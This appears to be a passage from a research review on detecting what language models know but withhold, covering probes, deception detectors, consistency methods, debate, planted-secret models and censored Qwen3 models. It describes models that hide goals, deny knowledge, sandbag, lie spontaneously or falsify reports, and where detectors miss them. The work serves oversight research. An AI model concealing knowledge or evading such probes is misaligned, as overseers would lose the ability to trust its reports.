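### How much the activations add

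Researchers can measure how much a probe adds to everything else they can observe, instead of comparing it with the model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained a detector on the question, the answer, the model's token probabilities and its consistency across repeated samples. Adding the activations raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions about computer security, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions for a Llama model. The multiple-choice gain had been 0.060 before they added the model's full response to the original detector's inputs, so the better baseline removed about a third of it.

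The open-ended result is weaker evidence against probes than it appears. The task was to detect security identifiers that the model had made up, and a detector that saw only the identifiers scored 0.983. This detector had largely learned from the labels which identifiers were fake, so the activations could add little.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested how well probes could predict a model's errors in guessing the next word. Across 14 models, controlling for the confidence of the output removed 60% of the probes' apparent signal. The remaining signal varied greatly with a model's architecture and training, but it was useful where it survived. On question answering, a probe that flagged 20% of answers caught about one in eight of the confident errors that monitoring the output had missed.

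Probes may also pick up how hard a question is instead of what the model knows. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on the model's own activations generally did no better than probes on a different model's. The models were either both right or both wrong on about 75 to 80% of questions, so one model's difficulties were a good guide to the other's.

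On the questions where the models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. A little information about which facts a model can recall is therefore available only from its own activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly small benefit, with activations improving predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. The paper suggests that this is because correctness depends on the world, so the model need not represent it at all, whereas refusing a question is the model's own decision and must be encoded somewhere inside it.

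Activations probably hold more knowledge than a careful reading of the output reveals, but for most questions the difference is small. The 40% figure is a fair measurement for small models, obscure facts and three ways of scoring the output, but it isn't a general estimate of how much knowledge models leave out of their output.

Probes can still be useful for finding latent knowledge. In all these comparisons the model had no reason to hide anything, so its output probabilities were reliable evidence of what it knew. A model trained to deny a fact might also give the denial a high probability, and then every method based on the output would get the fact wrong. Mallen and colleagues' models are closer to that situation, and the probe was far better than the output for them.

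### From one kind of falsehood to another

A probe is useful only if it works on statements unlike those it was trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four. They did poorly on sycophantic lies and on a test designed to separate what is true from what the user expects to hear. This is a serious weakness, because a human simulator gives false answers in exactly those cases.

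*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Probes trained only on falsehoods about a model's context also detected falsehoods about the model itself and politically motivated falsehoods. When a model with a hidden goal denied having it, the probes caught 94% of the denials with a false alarm rate of 2%. Their one clear failure was on a model made to deliberately underperform at mathematics, where their AUROC was 0.63.

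Some errors are hard for a probe to detect. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia because it has often seen the two together. Errors like this produce activations that largely overlap with those for correct recall, while answers invented from nothing produce different ones. A probe that misses the Sydney error has not necessarily failed to find hidden knowledge, because the model may not hold a better answer.

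Probes do not always work better on larger models. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) used probes to tell, before a model wrote anything, whether it knew the answer to a question. AUROC was 0.953 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 0.923 for a Gemma model with 12 billion, and 0.890 for a Gemma model with 31 billion. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend. But most of this research uses small models, and these results are a reason not to assume that its findings will hold for the most capable ones.

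### Detecting the intention to deceive

Many recent probes are meant to detect deception rather than truth. If a model sincerely believes something false, its statement is untrue but not deceptive, so a truth probe and a deception probe should give different results. Researchers often don't clearly distinguish the two. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and notes that some presented as deception probes were in effect trained as lie detectors. One of the eight learned its direction from a single pair of examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no".

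*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) shows that an intention probe can miss a model that sincerely holds a harmful view. The researchers trained one model to hide a harmful aim (the liar) and another to hold its harmful view sincerely (the fanatic). In the middle layers, the probe flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21% of the time. It also flagged an ordinary honest model 33% of the time, a high false-alarm rate. In one sense the probe was right about the fanatic, because the fanatic was saying what it believed. For the same reason, a debate between two copies of the fanatic would have no concealed belief to surface.

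To train a deception probe, researchers need examples of a model lying, and the easiest way to get them is to tell the model to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes this way and tested them on models that deceived without being told to, for example about insider trading.

Lie detectors can perform much worse on spontaneous lies than on instructed ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on a smaller Llama model and 0.98 on a larger one, but those figures combine both kinds of lie. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at its working threshold it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger. The missed lies were subtle, which may have made them harder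 to detect. The detector may also have learned to recognise the instruction to lie more than the lie itself. A model that withholds knowledge because of its training will not have received such an instruction.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns. When the threshold allowed 1%, it caught 18.9%. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 reports are false and the same rates apply. With the 2% threshold, the probe would catch about 6 of the false reports and flag about 20 honest ones, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong.

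The probe in that experiment also read activations from a different model than the agent that wrote the reports. The agent was a Gemini model, and the researchers ran its reports through GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe may therefore have recognised reports that look false to a reader, which is useful for auditing but is not evidence of what Gemini knew.

### When a direction counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why researchers might look for beliefs inside a model. An economist can let a person choose between a dollar if one event happens and a dollar if another does, and infer from the choice which event the person thinks is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar and may have no desire for it. But researchers can inspect and alter every number inside a model, and they don't have that access to a brain.

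They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know.
- *Coherence*: it should respect logic, for example by not rating a statement and its negation both as likely.
- *Uniformity*: the same representation should work across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model should rely on it when deciding what to output.

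Most probe studies report accuracy, which is the easiest standard to meet. Marks and Tegmark note that some earlier probes were accurate on ordinary statements but failed on ones containing the word "not", so they weren't coherent. Their own probes transferred from statements about numbers to statements about Spanish vocabulary, which supports uniformity, although the trouble with sycophantic lies suggests that this uniformity is limited. Contrast-consistent search uses coherence instead of labels to train its probe.

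The most important standard for latent knowledge is whether the model uses the information, because a probe can extract something the model never works out for itself. Buckmann and colleagues give the example of mortgage arrears in Orange County, California. If the exact figure was never in the training data, the language model may store only general information about the county's economy. A linear model trained on other counties can use that information to make a good estimate. But the linear model may be working out the estimate itself, using what it learned from the labels, in which case the language model wasn't withholding an answer.

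Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by changing its activations, as Marks and Tegmark did. If adding the probe's direction to the activations changes the model's later output, the model is at least sensitive to that direction. Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this test for the threshold they identified. Without such a test, a high AUROC shows only that someone with labels and a linear classifier can extract the information.

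### What probes need and what they avoid

A probe needs access to the model's activations. Buckmann and colleagues knew of no leading company that gave outsiders this access to its proprietary models, so they used open ones. An outside auditor who can only exchange text with a model can run a debate but can't train a probe.

A probe also needs labels that people can trust, though Buckmann and colleagues found that a few dozen were usually enough. It is harder to ensure that the labelled cases resemble, in the respects that matter, the cases people can't judge. If an attack on the SmartVault relies on physics that nobody understands, no labelled example will include it, and people have to hope that the probe's direction still represents the same thing in that case. Instead of labels of this kind, debate needs a judge who can check the arguments.

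A probe doesn't require the model to cooperate. If two copies of a model both leave out a fact, a debate between them won't reveal it, but a probe can still score a statement of that fact. The model also doesn't have to be able to justify what it represents, so a probe might reach intuitive knowledge that no debater could turn into a short argument.

Someone still has to write the statements that a probe tests. "The diamond is in the vault" is an obvious one, and a good probe might reveal that the model represents it as false. But it would not reveal the screen in front of the camera, because nobody would have thought to test a statement about one. A debater trying to win could bring up the screen unprompted.

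## Finding beliefs by their consistency

Consistency methods search for a model's beliefs using logic instead of the trusted labels that other probes need. If a model believes that the diamond is in the vault, it should not also believe that the diamond isn't there. Most other things a model keeps track of, such as the length of a sentence or whether it mentions a city, need not reverse when a statement is negated. If beliefs are almost the only things in a model that do reverse, a search for that reversal ought to find them.

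### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this idea into a method, contrast-consistent search. It starts from a list of yes-or-no questions, and nobody needs to know the answers:

1. Write out each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true.
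2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version, and the average "No" activations from every "No" version. Without this normalisation, the probe could simply detect which word came last.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each set of activations into a probability that the text is true.

Write $p^+$ for the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the probability it gives to the "No" version. Training minimises the average, over all the questions, of

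$$L = \left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2.$$

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is zero when the probe assigns one version a probability of 0.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
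| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that always answers 0.5 is perfectly consistent, so the loss needs the confidence term. To answer a question, the method averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. In the first row that gives 0.85, so the answer is yes.

The last two rows show that a probe that gets every question wrong has the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading of the probe's output was more accurate, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also describe a way to choose between the two readings using conjunctions. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" always gives a false sentence, so in principle the probe's output on such sentences shows which end of its scale means "false".

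Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after an adjustment for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%.

In a test that bears more directly on latent knowledge, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, hoping that the models would imitate them. UnifiedQA did, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations therefore still contained correct answers that it was no longer giving. But most of the other models ignored the misleading examples, and a model that copies errors from its prompt is a much milder problem than one trained to deny what it knows.

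### A character's opinions are consistent too

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out knowledge. Let $h$ be any feature of a question that is either 1 or 0, and take the probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Its loss is

$$\left[h - (1-(1-h))\right]^2 + \min(h,\,1-h)^2 = 0.$$

In the SmartVault, suppose the probe $h$ is a human simulator, which gives 1 to the answer a person watching the camera would choose and 0 to the other. The thief has put up a screen, so when the question is whether the diamond is in the vault, $h$ gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". This is wrong, but the loss is zero, just as it would be for a probe that tracked the diamond itself and gave 0 and 1. Adding questions about the door, the lights and the guard doesn't help, because the watcher has consistent opinions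 about them as well.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Replacing both probabilities with one minus their original values, on any chosen set of questions, leaves the loss unchanged. This requires a small correction to the loss formula, which otherwise favours low probabilities. Without the correction, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, but replacing them with 0.1 and 0.8 lowers it to 0.02.

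The theorems show that misleading probes exist, but not that training will find one or that a linear probe can express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. They asked models whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many had instead learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed", some perfectly.

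They then replaced the random word with a randomly chosen opinion from a character, Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

That explanation doesn't fit another experiment, in which Alice never gave an opinion on the final question. The prompt contained worked examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic. She sorted them correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. Those probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

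A probe trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers, but the search had found a more prominent feature instead. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a standard technique that finds the direction along which the activations vary most, with no requirement of consistency. Its predictions were much the same as those of contrast-consistent search, so the consistency requirement apparently contributed little even when the search succeeded.

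Collin Burns suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, in which case people could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

Levinstein and Herrmann had raised similar objections earlier in 2023, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They later proposed four standards for beliefs in models, of which coherence is only one. In the 2023 paper, they trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model, using labeled statements on several subjects. The probes were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts they had not seen, but only 37 to 41% accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies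 to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60%. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann also found that contrast-consistent search sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth.

Those experiments used models that are now several generations old, but the first theorem still applies because it doesn't depend on the model. Later work has tried to remove the distractions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the pairs of activations into groups and normalises each group separately, so that a difference between groups, such as "Banana" versus "Shed", has less influence on the probe. This helps with distractions that divide the data into groups, but nothing in the method favours a model's own beliefs over those of a character.

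### Logic in more capable models

Levinstein and Herrmann's result left open whether the probe or the model caused the failure. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the model did. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics, such as animals and cities, and tested them on the negated versions. They used eight Llama models and counted a topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5, a low threshold because random guessing scores 0.5.

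| Model | Topics on which probes handled negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, both versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, both versions of each | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained to follow instructions | 6 of 6 |

The choice of probe made almost no difference for the more capable models. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though on three topics they did clearly better on pairs joined by "and". To check that the probes weren't creating the truth direction, Bao and colleagues replaced the same model's weights with random numbers. AUROC on held-out statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

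This is good evidence that truth directions become more logically consistent as models improve, which strengthens the case for treating them as beliefs. However, the probes were trained on labels, so consistency under "not", "and" and "or" only checked a direction that people had already found. A direction that represented what most people believe would also pass this check.

### Internal coherence maximisation

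Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency across a whole set of judgements instead of between a statement and its negation. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, takes a list of unlabelled claims and searches for the labels that are easiest to predict from one another. It uses the model's word probabilities and does not need its activations.

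To score a set of labels, the method puts all the labelled claims except one into a prompt and records the probability that the model gives to the missing label. It does this for every claim. If $y_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$ and $I$ counts the contradictions, the score is

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}) \;-\; I.$$

A contradiction might be two different answers to the same sum, both labelled true. The number $\alpha$, usually between 20 and 50, sets how much predictability counts. Counting contradictions rules out the trivial solution of giving every claim the same label, which would make each label easy to guess.

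If the claim "honesty is more harmless than lying" is labelled true, the model readily predicts that "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is true too. Labelling both claims false would also form a pattern, but the model gives that labelling a lower probability because it has learned what "true" and "harmless" mean. The method therefore avoids the difficulty that contrast-consistent search had in telling which end of its scale meant true and which meant false.

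Nobody could try every set of labels, since 2,560 claims can be labeled in $2^{2560}$ ways. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most probable, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, the search still keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in score, so that it doesn't get stuck. $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. The search keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 61% of the time when $T$ is 10 and less than 1% of the time when $T$ is 1.

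Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. The table compares these models' accuracy with that of models trained on existing labels. The existing labels were correct answers, except for the comparisons of chatbot replies, which used ordinary human ratings.

| Task | Existing labels | Internal coherence maximisation | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
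| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The most relevant result for latent knowledge comes from a task in which the model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. People chose correctly 60% of the time. The method reached about 80%, the same as training on the correct answers, so it brought out an ability that the people supervising the model lacked, and they could not have labelled the examples reliably themselves.

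Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about as well overall as one trained with professional human ratings. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

The method can find only a concept that already stands out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. They also started from models trained only to predict text. Those models had not yet been trained to please an evaluator or to deny anything, so the experiments don't show what the method would recover from a censored model such as Qwen3.

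### Whose beliefs does coherence find?

Farquhar and colleagues predicted that more sophisticated consistency methods would also pick up the beliefs of simulated characters. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) did this deliberately in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They asked the model to label survey answers as people from a given country or political party would, and used internal coherence maximisation to find labels that were consistent with each other. With those labels as examples, a chatbot predicted the answers of Democrats, Republicans and independents to new questions with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% when the examples were real survey results.

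Coherence mattered more than getting each label right. When Mahbub and colleagues changed labels at random, keeping the same share correct but making them less coherent, accuracy on the two sets of survey questions dropped by about eight points. Searching for coherent labels is useful for predicting opinions, but less suited to finding a model's own beliefs, because the model evidently holds many coherent outlooks and the prompt determines which one the search recovers. Coherence would not stop the search from recovering the outlook of the model's evaluator.

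Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when the prompt asks for truth but something else stands out more. Instead of internal coherence maximisation, they used a procedure that needs much less compute, in which a model labels examples, then relabels them with its previous labels as a guide. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in the earlier *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, compared simple methods of this kind with internal coherence maximisation and found the labels about equally accurate. *Three Concrete Challenges* also covers contrast-consistent search and several other probes.

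In one test, each maths problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than 5. Another test used prompts about whether political statements were factually correct, and almost every method produced labels that matched the speaker's politics better than the facts.

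The methods' predictions were also about as confident on normative political claims, which have no agreed answer, as on maths. When nearly all the training examples were harmless computer commands, most methods were poor at recognising malicious ones. The exception was a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, which reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the larger model.

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. People use these methods when they have no correct answers, so they may be unable to tell that the labels track politics or a character's opinion. The researchers did not study models that deliberately interfere with the search.

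Even without a distracting character, the most coherent set of answers is not necessarily honest in Friedl and colleagues' sense. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions about which sauce a person puts on burgers and which on fries. Suppose a model thinks there is a 30% chance that the person uses mayonnaise for both, and a 17.5% chance of each of four other combinations, such as mustard with ketchup.

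Mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair of answers, so it is the most coherent. But on each question alone, mayonnaise has a probability of only 30% and each alternative has 35%, so an honest answer about burgers would be one of the alternatives. The score that Wen and colleagues use puts mayonnaise even further ahead, because if either answer is mayonnaise, the other is certain to be mayonnaise too.

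Qiu and colleagues prove that, when some correct labels are available, favoring coherent answers has a stronger accuracy guarantee the closer the model's expectations are to reality. They attribute the method's success to what the model learned from predicting text. The 90.9% result on common misconceptions is evidence that the method does not simply reproduce what people commonly get wrong. But people have exposed those misconceptions in writing many times, so the result is much weaker evidence about errors that nobody has noticed.

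### Disagreement inside one model

Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, look for inconsistency between the stages of a single calculation. They ask a model whether a claim is true or false, and treat its activations at each layer, for the last few words of the prompt, as arguments. They then apply the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to each argument to see whether it leans towards "True" or "False". Neighbouring arguments count as supporting each other if they lean the same way and attacking each other if they don't. The "debate" is a metaphor, since the method involves no second model, judge or reward.

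Each argument has an initial strength $\tau$ between −1 (false) and 1 (true). If $E$ is the sum of the strengths of the arguments that feed into it, its final strength is

$$\sigma = \tanh(E) + \tau\,\left(1 - \tanh|E|\right).$$

If an argument starts with a strength of 0.4 and receives a total of −0.5, it ends at about −0.25, so the opposing arguments have turned it from weak support into weak opposition. The final strength of the last argument in the chain determines the verdict.

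On average, the verdict matched the model's own answer 83.6% of the time for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 96.6% for one with 13 billion. Averaging the arguments matched it 80.0% and 90.0% of the time, respectively. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is currently not significantly more faithful than simpler ones, such as probing each layer.

Finding knowledge the model doesn't state requires using the disagreement to detect false answers, rather than matching the model's answer. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on features of the disagreement, using answers labelled correct or incorrect, and it detected false answers with an average AUROC of 0.82. An existing probe did equally well. The most informative feature was how much the arguments varied in the middle layers.

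One comparison suggests that readings that better match the model's answers can be worse at detecting false ones. When Chen and colleagues replaced the final step with a version tuned to make each layer's reading resemble the model's eventual output, agreement with the model's answers rose from 86.6% to 93.2%, but AUROC for detecting false answers fell from 0.87 to 0.67. Disagreement between layers may therefore be a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the right answer, and it would miss a falsehood that the model represented consistently at every layer.

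### What an opponent can add

Qiu and colleagues argue that debate is a way of maximising coherence. In the version they analyse, each side repeatedly rewrites its argument in response to the other's, and over time the process tends towards pairs of arguments to which the model assigns a high joint probability. Their proof includes no judge and no reward for winning, so it describes copies of a model exchanging drafts better than it describes the game that Irving and colleagues proposed.

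In that game, a debater can point to contradictions between its opponent's answers, as in the cross-examination of a saved copy, or between an answer and something outside the model. Suppose Alice says that the diamond is safe, the door stayed shut and the video is genuine. These claims fit together, so they pass a consistency test. Bob then tells the judge to look at the log of a scale under the diamond, where the weight drops to zero at midnight, contradicting Alice's claim that the diamond is safe.

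Including the scale's reading in the prompt might change which set of labels is most coherent, but the person running the consistency method would first have to realise that the scale mattered. In a debate, Bob has a reason to point out the one reading that contradicts Alice's story, and the judge only has to check it.

This advantage disappears if the thief has also altered the scale's log. Both stories then fit all the evidence anyone can check, so the judge can only compare how coherent they are. The advantage also disappears when the judge has no independent source for a fact, or when neither debater can point to the reading that matters.

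If training has taught both copies to deny the same fact, a consistency method could do better than debate, just as a probe could. But the search would have to find the model's own belief about the diamond instead of the watcher's.

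## Tests on models known to be withholding something

Most experiments on debate, probes and consistency methods used models that were not withholding anything, so a method that improved on their ordinary answers may only have corrected mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions wrongly and a new method gets 50 of them right. Random guessing would also get about 50 right, even if the model knew none of the answers.

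A fair test needs a model that demonstrably has a fact and denies or omits it when asked. The researchers also have to know the fact, or they can't tell when a method has recovered it. Cywiński and colleagues met these conditions by planting secrets in models. This gives strong evidence that the models have the knowledge, but the concealment is artificial. Casademunt and colleagues used models that their developer had trained to censor political topics. That concealment is real, but it is harder to establish exactly what knowledge the models have.

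### Three planted secrets

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model. One acted on the user's gender but denied knowing it. Another played a word game in which it hinted at a secret word (for example, "gold") without saying it. The word did not appear in the 300 training conversations, so the model had to work it out from the hints and guesses. The third received an ordinary question with an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into letters, digits and symbols. It learned to follow the instruction, for example to reply in Polish, without revealing it.

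To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave each one a task that depended on its secret. One task was the gender questions described earlier. They also asked the word-game model for hints about a word of its choice, to see whether it kept choosing the secret one, and gave the other model new coded instructions to follow. The original models scored at or near chance. The trained models did about as well as an original model with the secret in its prompt.

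A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it a question, the model's reply and the output of one elicitation method. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the coded instruction. The auditor was smaller because people may one day have to check models more capable than any they can trust. For the coded instructions, the researchers picked an auditor that couldn't decode Base64, because otherwise it could have read the secret directly.

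The best methods, which used only text, were starting the model's reply for it and having the model write the user's side of the conversation. When the questions asked for the secret outright, these methods let the auditor correctly guess the gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time.

Methods that used activations also helped the auditor, but less. One identified the words that the model's activations favored at a middle layer, and another split the activations into features that people could label. To check that this information came from the secret, the researchers applied the same methods to the original models. This did not help the auditor, except for a weak signal about the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

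The activation methods probably did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations at that moment. A probe could have the same problem. Reading a fact from a model's activations may first require giving the model a reason to use that fact.

Almost no method recovered the secret word through direct questions. Combining methods or asking for the word in another language worked notably better, so the training seems to have blocked one English word more than the knowledge behind it.

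Planted secrets can also be too easy to find. In an earlier version of the experiment, the word-game and gender models trained almost entirely on material related to their secrets, which left traces that made activation methods look unrealistically good on the word game. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Even so, a longer conversation with the models might have uncovered their secrets without any special method.

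### Facts that a developer trained a model to suppress

Casademunt and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. They began with 960 questions on 12 topics, had the larger model answer each one five times, and kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, answered every question 20 times to establish what a full answer should contain. A claim counted as a fact if it appeared at least three times and a different model judged it correct. This produced more than 1,500 facts. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen protests, the facts included the use of candles and the "Tank Man" image.

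Each method then produced ten answers per question. A fact counted as stated if more of the ten answers gave it correctly than contradicted it. The table shows the share of facts each model stated and the share it contradicted.

| Method | 32B: stated | 32B: contradicted | 8B: stated | 8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Instruction to be accurate | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
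| Examples of truthful answers | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Continuing plain text instead of a chat | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Honesty training | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| Uncensored GPT-4.1 mini | 97.8% | 0.8% | 97.8% | 0.8% |

Honesty training almost tripled the number of facts that the smaller model stated. The training examples showed a model answering truthfully despite an instruction to deceive, or admitting to an earlier deception. None of them concerned the censored topics, so they couldn't have taught the model the missing facts. Examples written by the censored models also generally worked better than examples from a Western model. Together, these results are strong evidence that the smaller model already knew many of these facts.

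Asking the smaller model for accuracy barely changed its total, while the share of questions it refused rose from 17.6% to 35.4%. On the larger model, examples of truthful answers worked better than honesty training and didn't require changing its weights.

Some of these methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. Answers also became more truthful when the examples were everyday conversations unrelated to truthfulness, and when the researchers trained the model on ordinary chat data. Perhaps the models had learned to censor mainly at the start of a conversation, and a long prompt put them in a situation that training had not covered.

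The two prompting methods also worked on much larger models. Giving DeepSeek-R1 examples of truthful answers raised the share of facts it stated from 26% to 92%. Having Qwen3.5-397B continue plain text raised its share from about 40% to 81%. Censorship in these models therefore looks fairly shallow, so they are an easier test than a model that had learned to hide something thoroughly.

No method removed all the falsehoods. After honesty training, the smaller model still contradicted a fifth of the facts, and 37% of its individual answers contradicted at least one, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1 mini. It is hard to tell how much of this was still suppression, because the model may never have learned some of the facts, or may have learned the official version as true and so given false answers honestly.

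### Having the model judge its own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways to detect the false answers without correcting them. The simplest was to show a censored model one of its own answers, as if another model had written it, and ask whether the answer was accurate. In a second version, they asked the model whether its last response contained anything inaccurate or biased.

They scored each method by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers it flagged and the share of truthful answers it let through. The larger model flagged 80.9% of its false answers and wrongly flagged 8.3% of its truthful ones, so its balanced accuracy was

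$$\frac{80.9 + (100 - 8.3)}{2} = 86.3\%.$$

| What judged the answers | 32B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The censored model, judging "another model's" answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The censored model, asked about its own last answer | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| A probe on the censored model | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The larger model came within six points of the uncensored one, even though it had written the false answers itself. The smaller model was 13 points behind, so "near the ceiling" fits it less well. The task was also easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers left out answers that were hard to label as truthful or untruthful.

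The smaller model flagged 95.5% of its false answers when they were presented as another model's. When asked about its own last answer, it reported a problem in only 20.5% of false answers and in 51.6% of truthful ones, which is worse than chance. The model evidently could recognise the falsehoods, but whether it reported them depended on whether the answer was presented as its own.

The probe was trained on pairs of conversations in which the model made exactly the same true statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. In one conversation the user had asked for accurate information, and in the other for false information. The training data included nothing about Chinese politics, yet on the smaller model the probe worked almost as well as self-classification.

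The detector worked less well on the larger model. The researchers had set its threshold to flag only 1% of ordinary chat responses, but it flagged 43% of that model's truthful answers on censored topics. It may have been reacting partly to the sensitive subject and not just to falsehood.

These results make self-classification a high bar for debate, because it takes only one extra question and no second debater. But it only evaluates an answer somebody already has. If a censored model judges that an account of Xinjiang is false, the person asking still doesn't know what happened there.

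### Putting activations into words

A probe has the same limitation, because it can only score statements that someone has written. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in words. They run the model they want to examine on some text, record its activations, and insert them into a second model's input in place of ordinary words, along with a question such as "What is the secret word?" The second model is usually a copy of the first with extra training.

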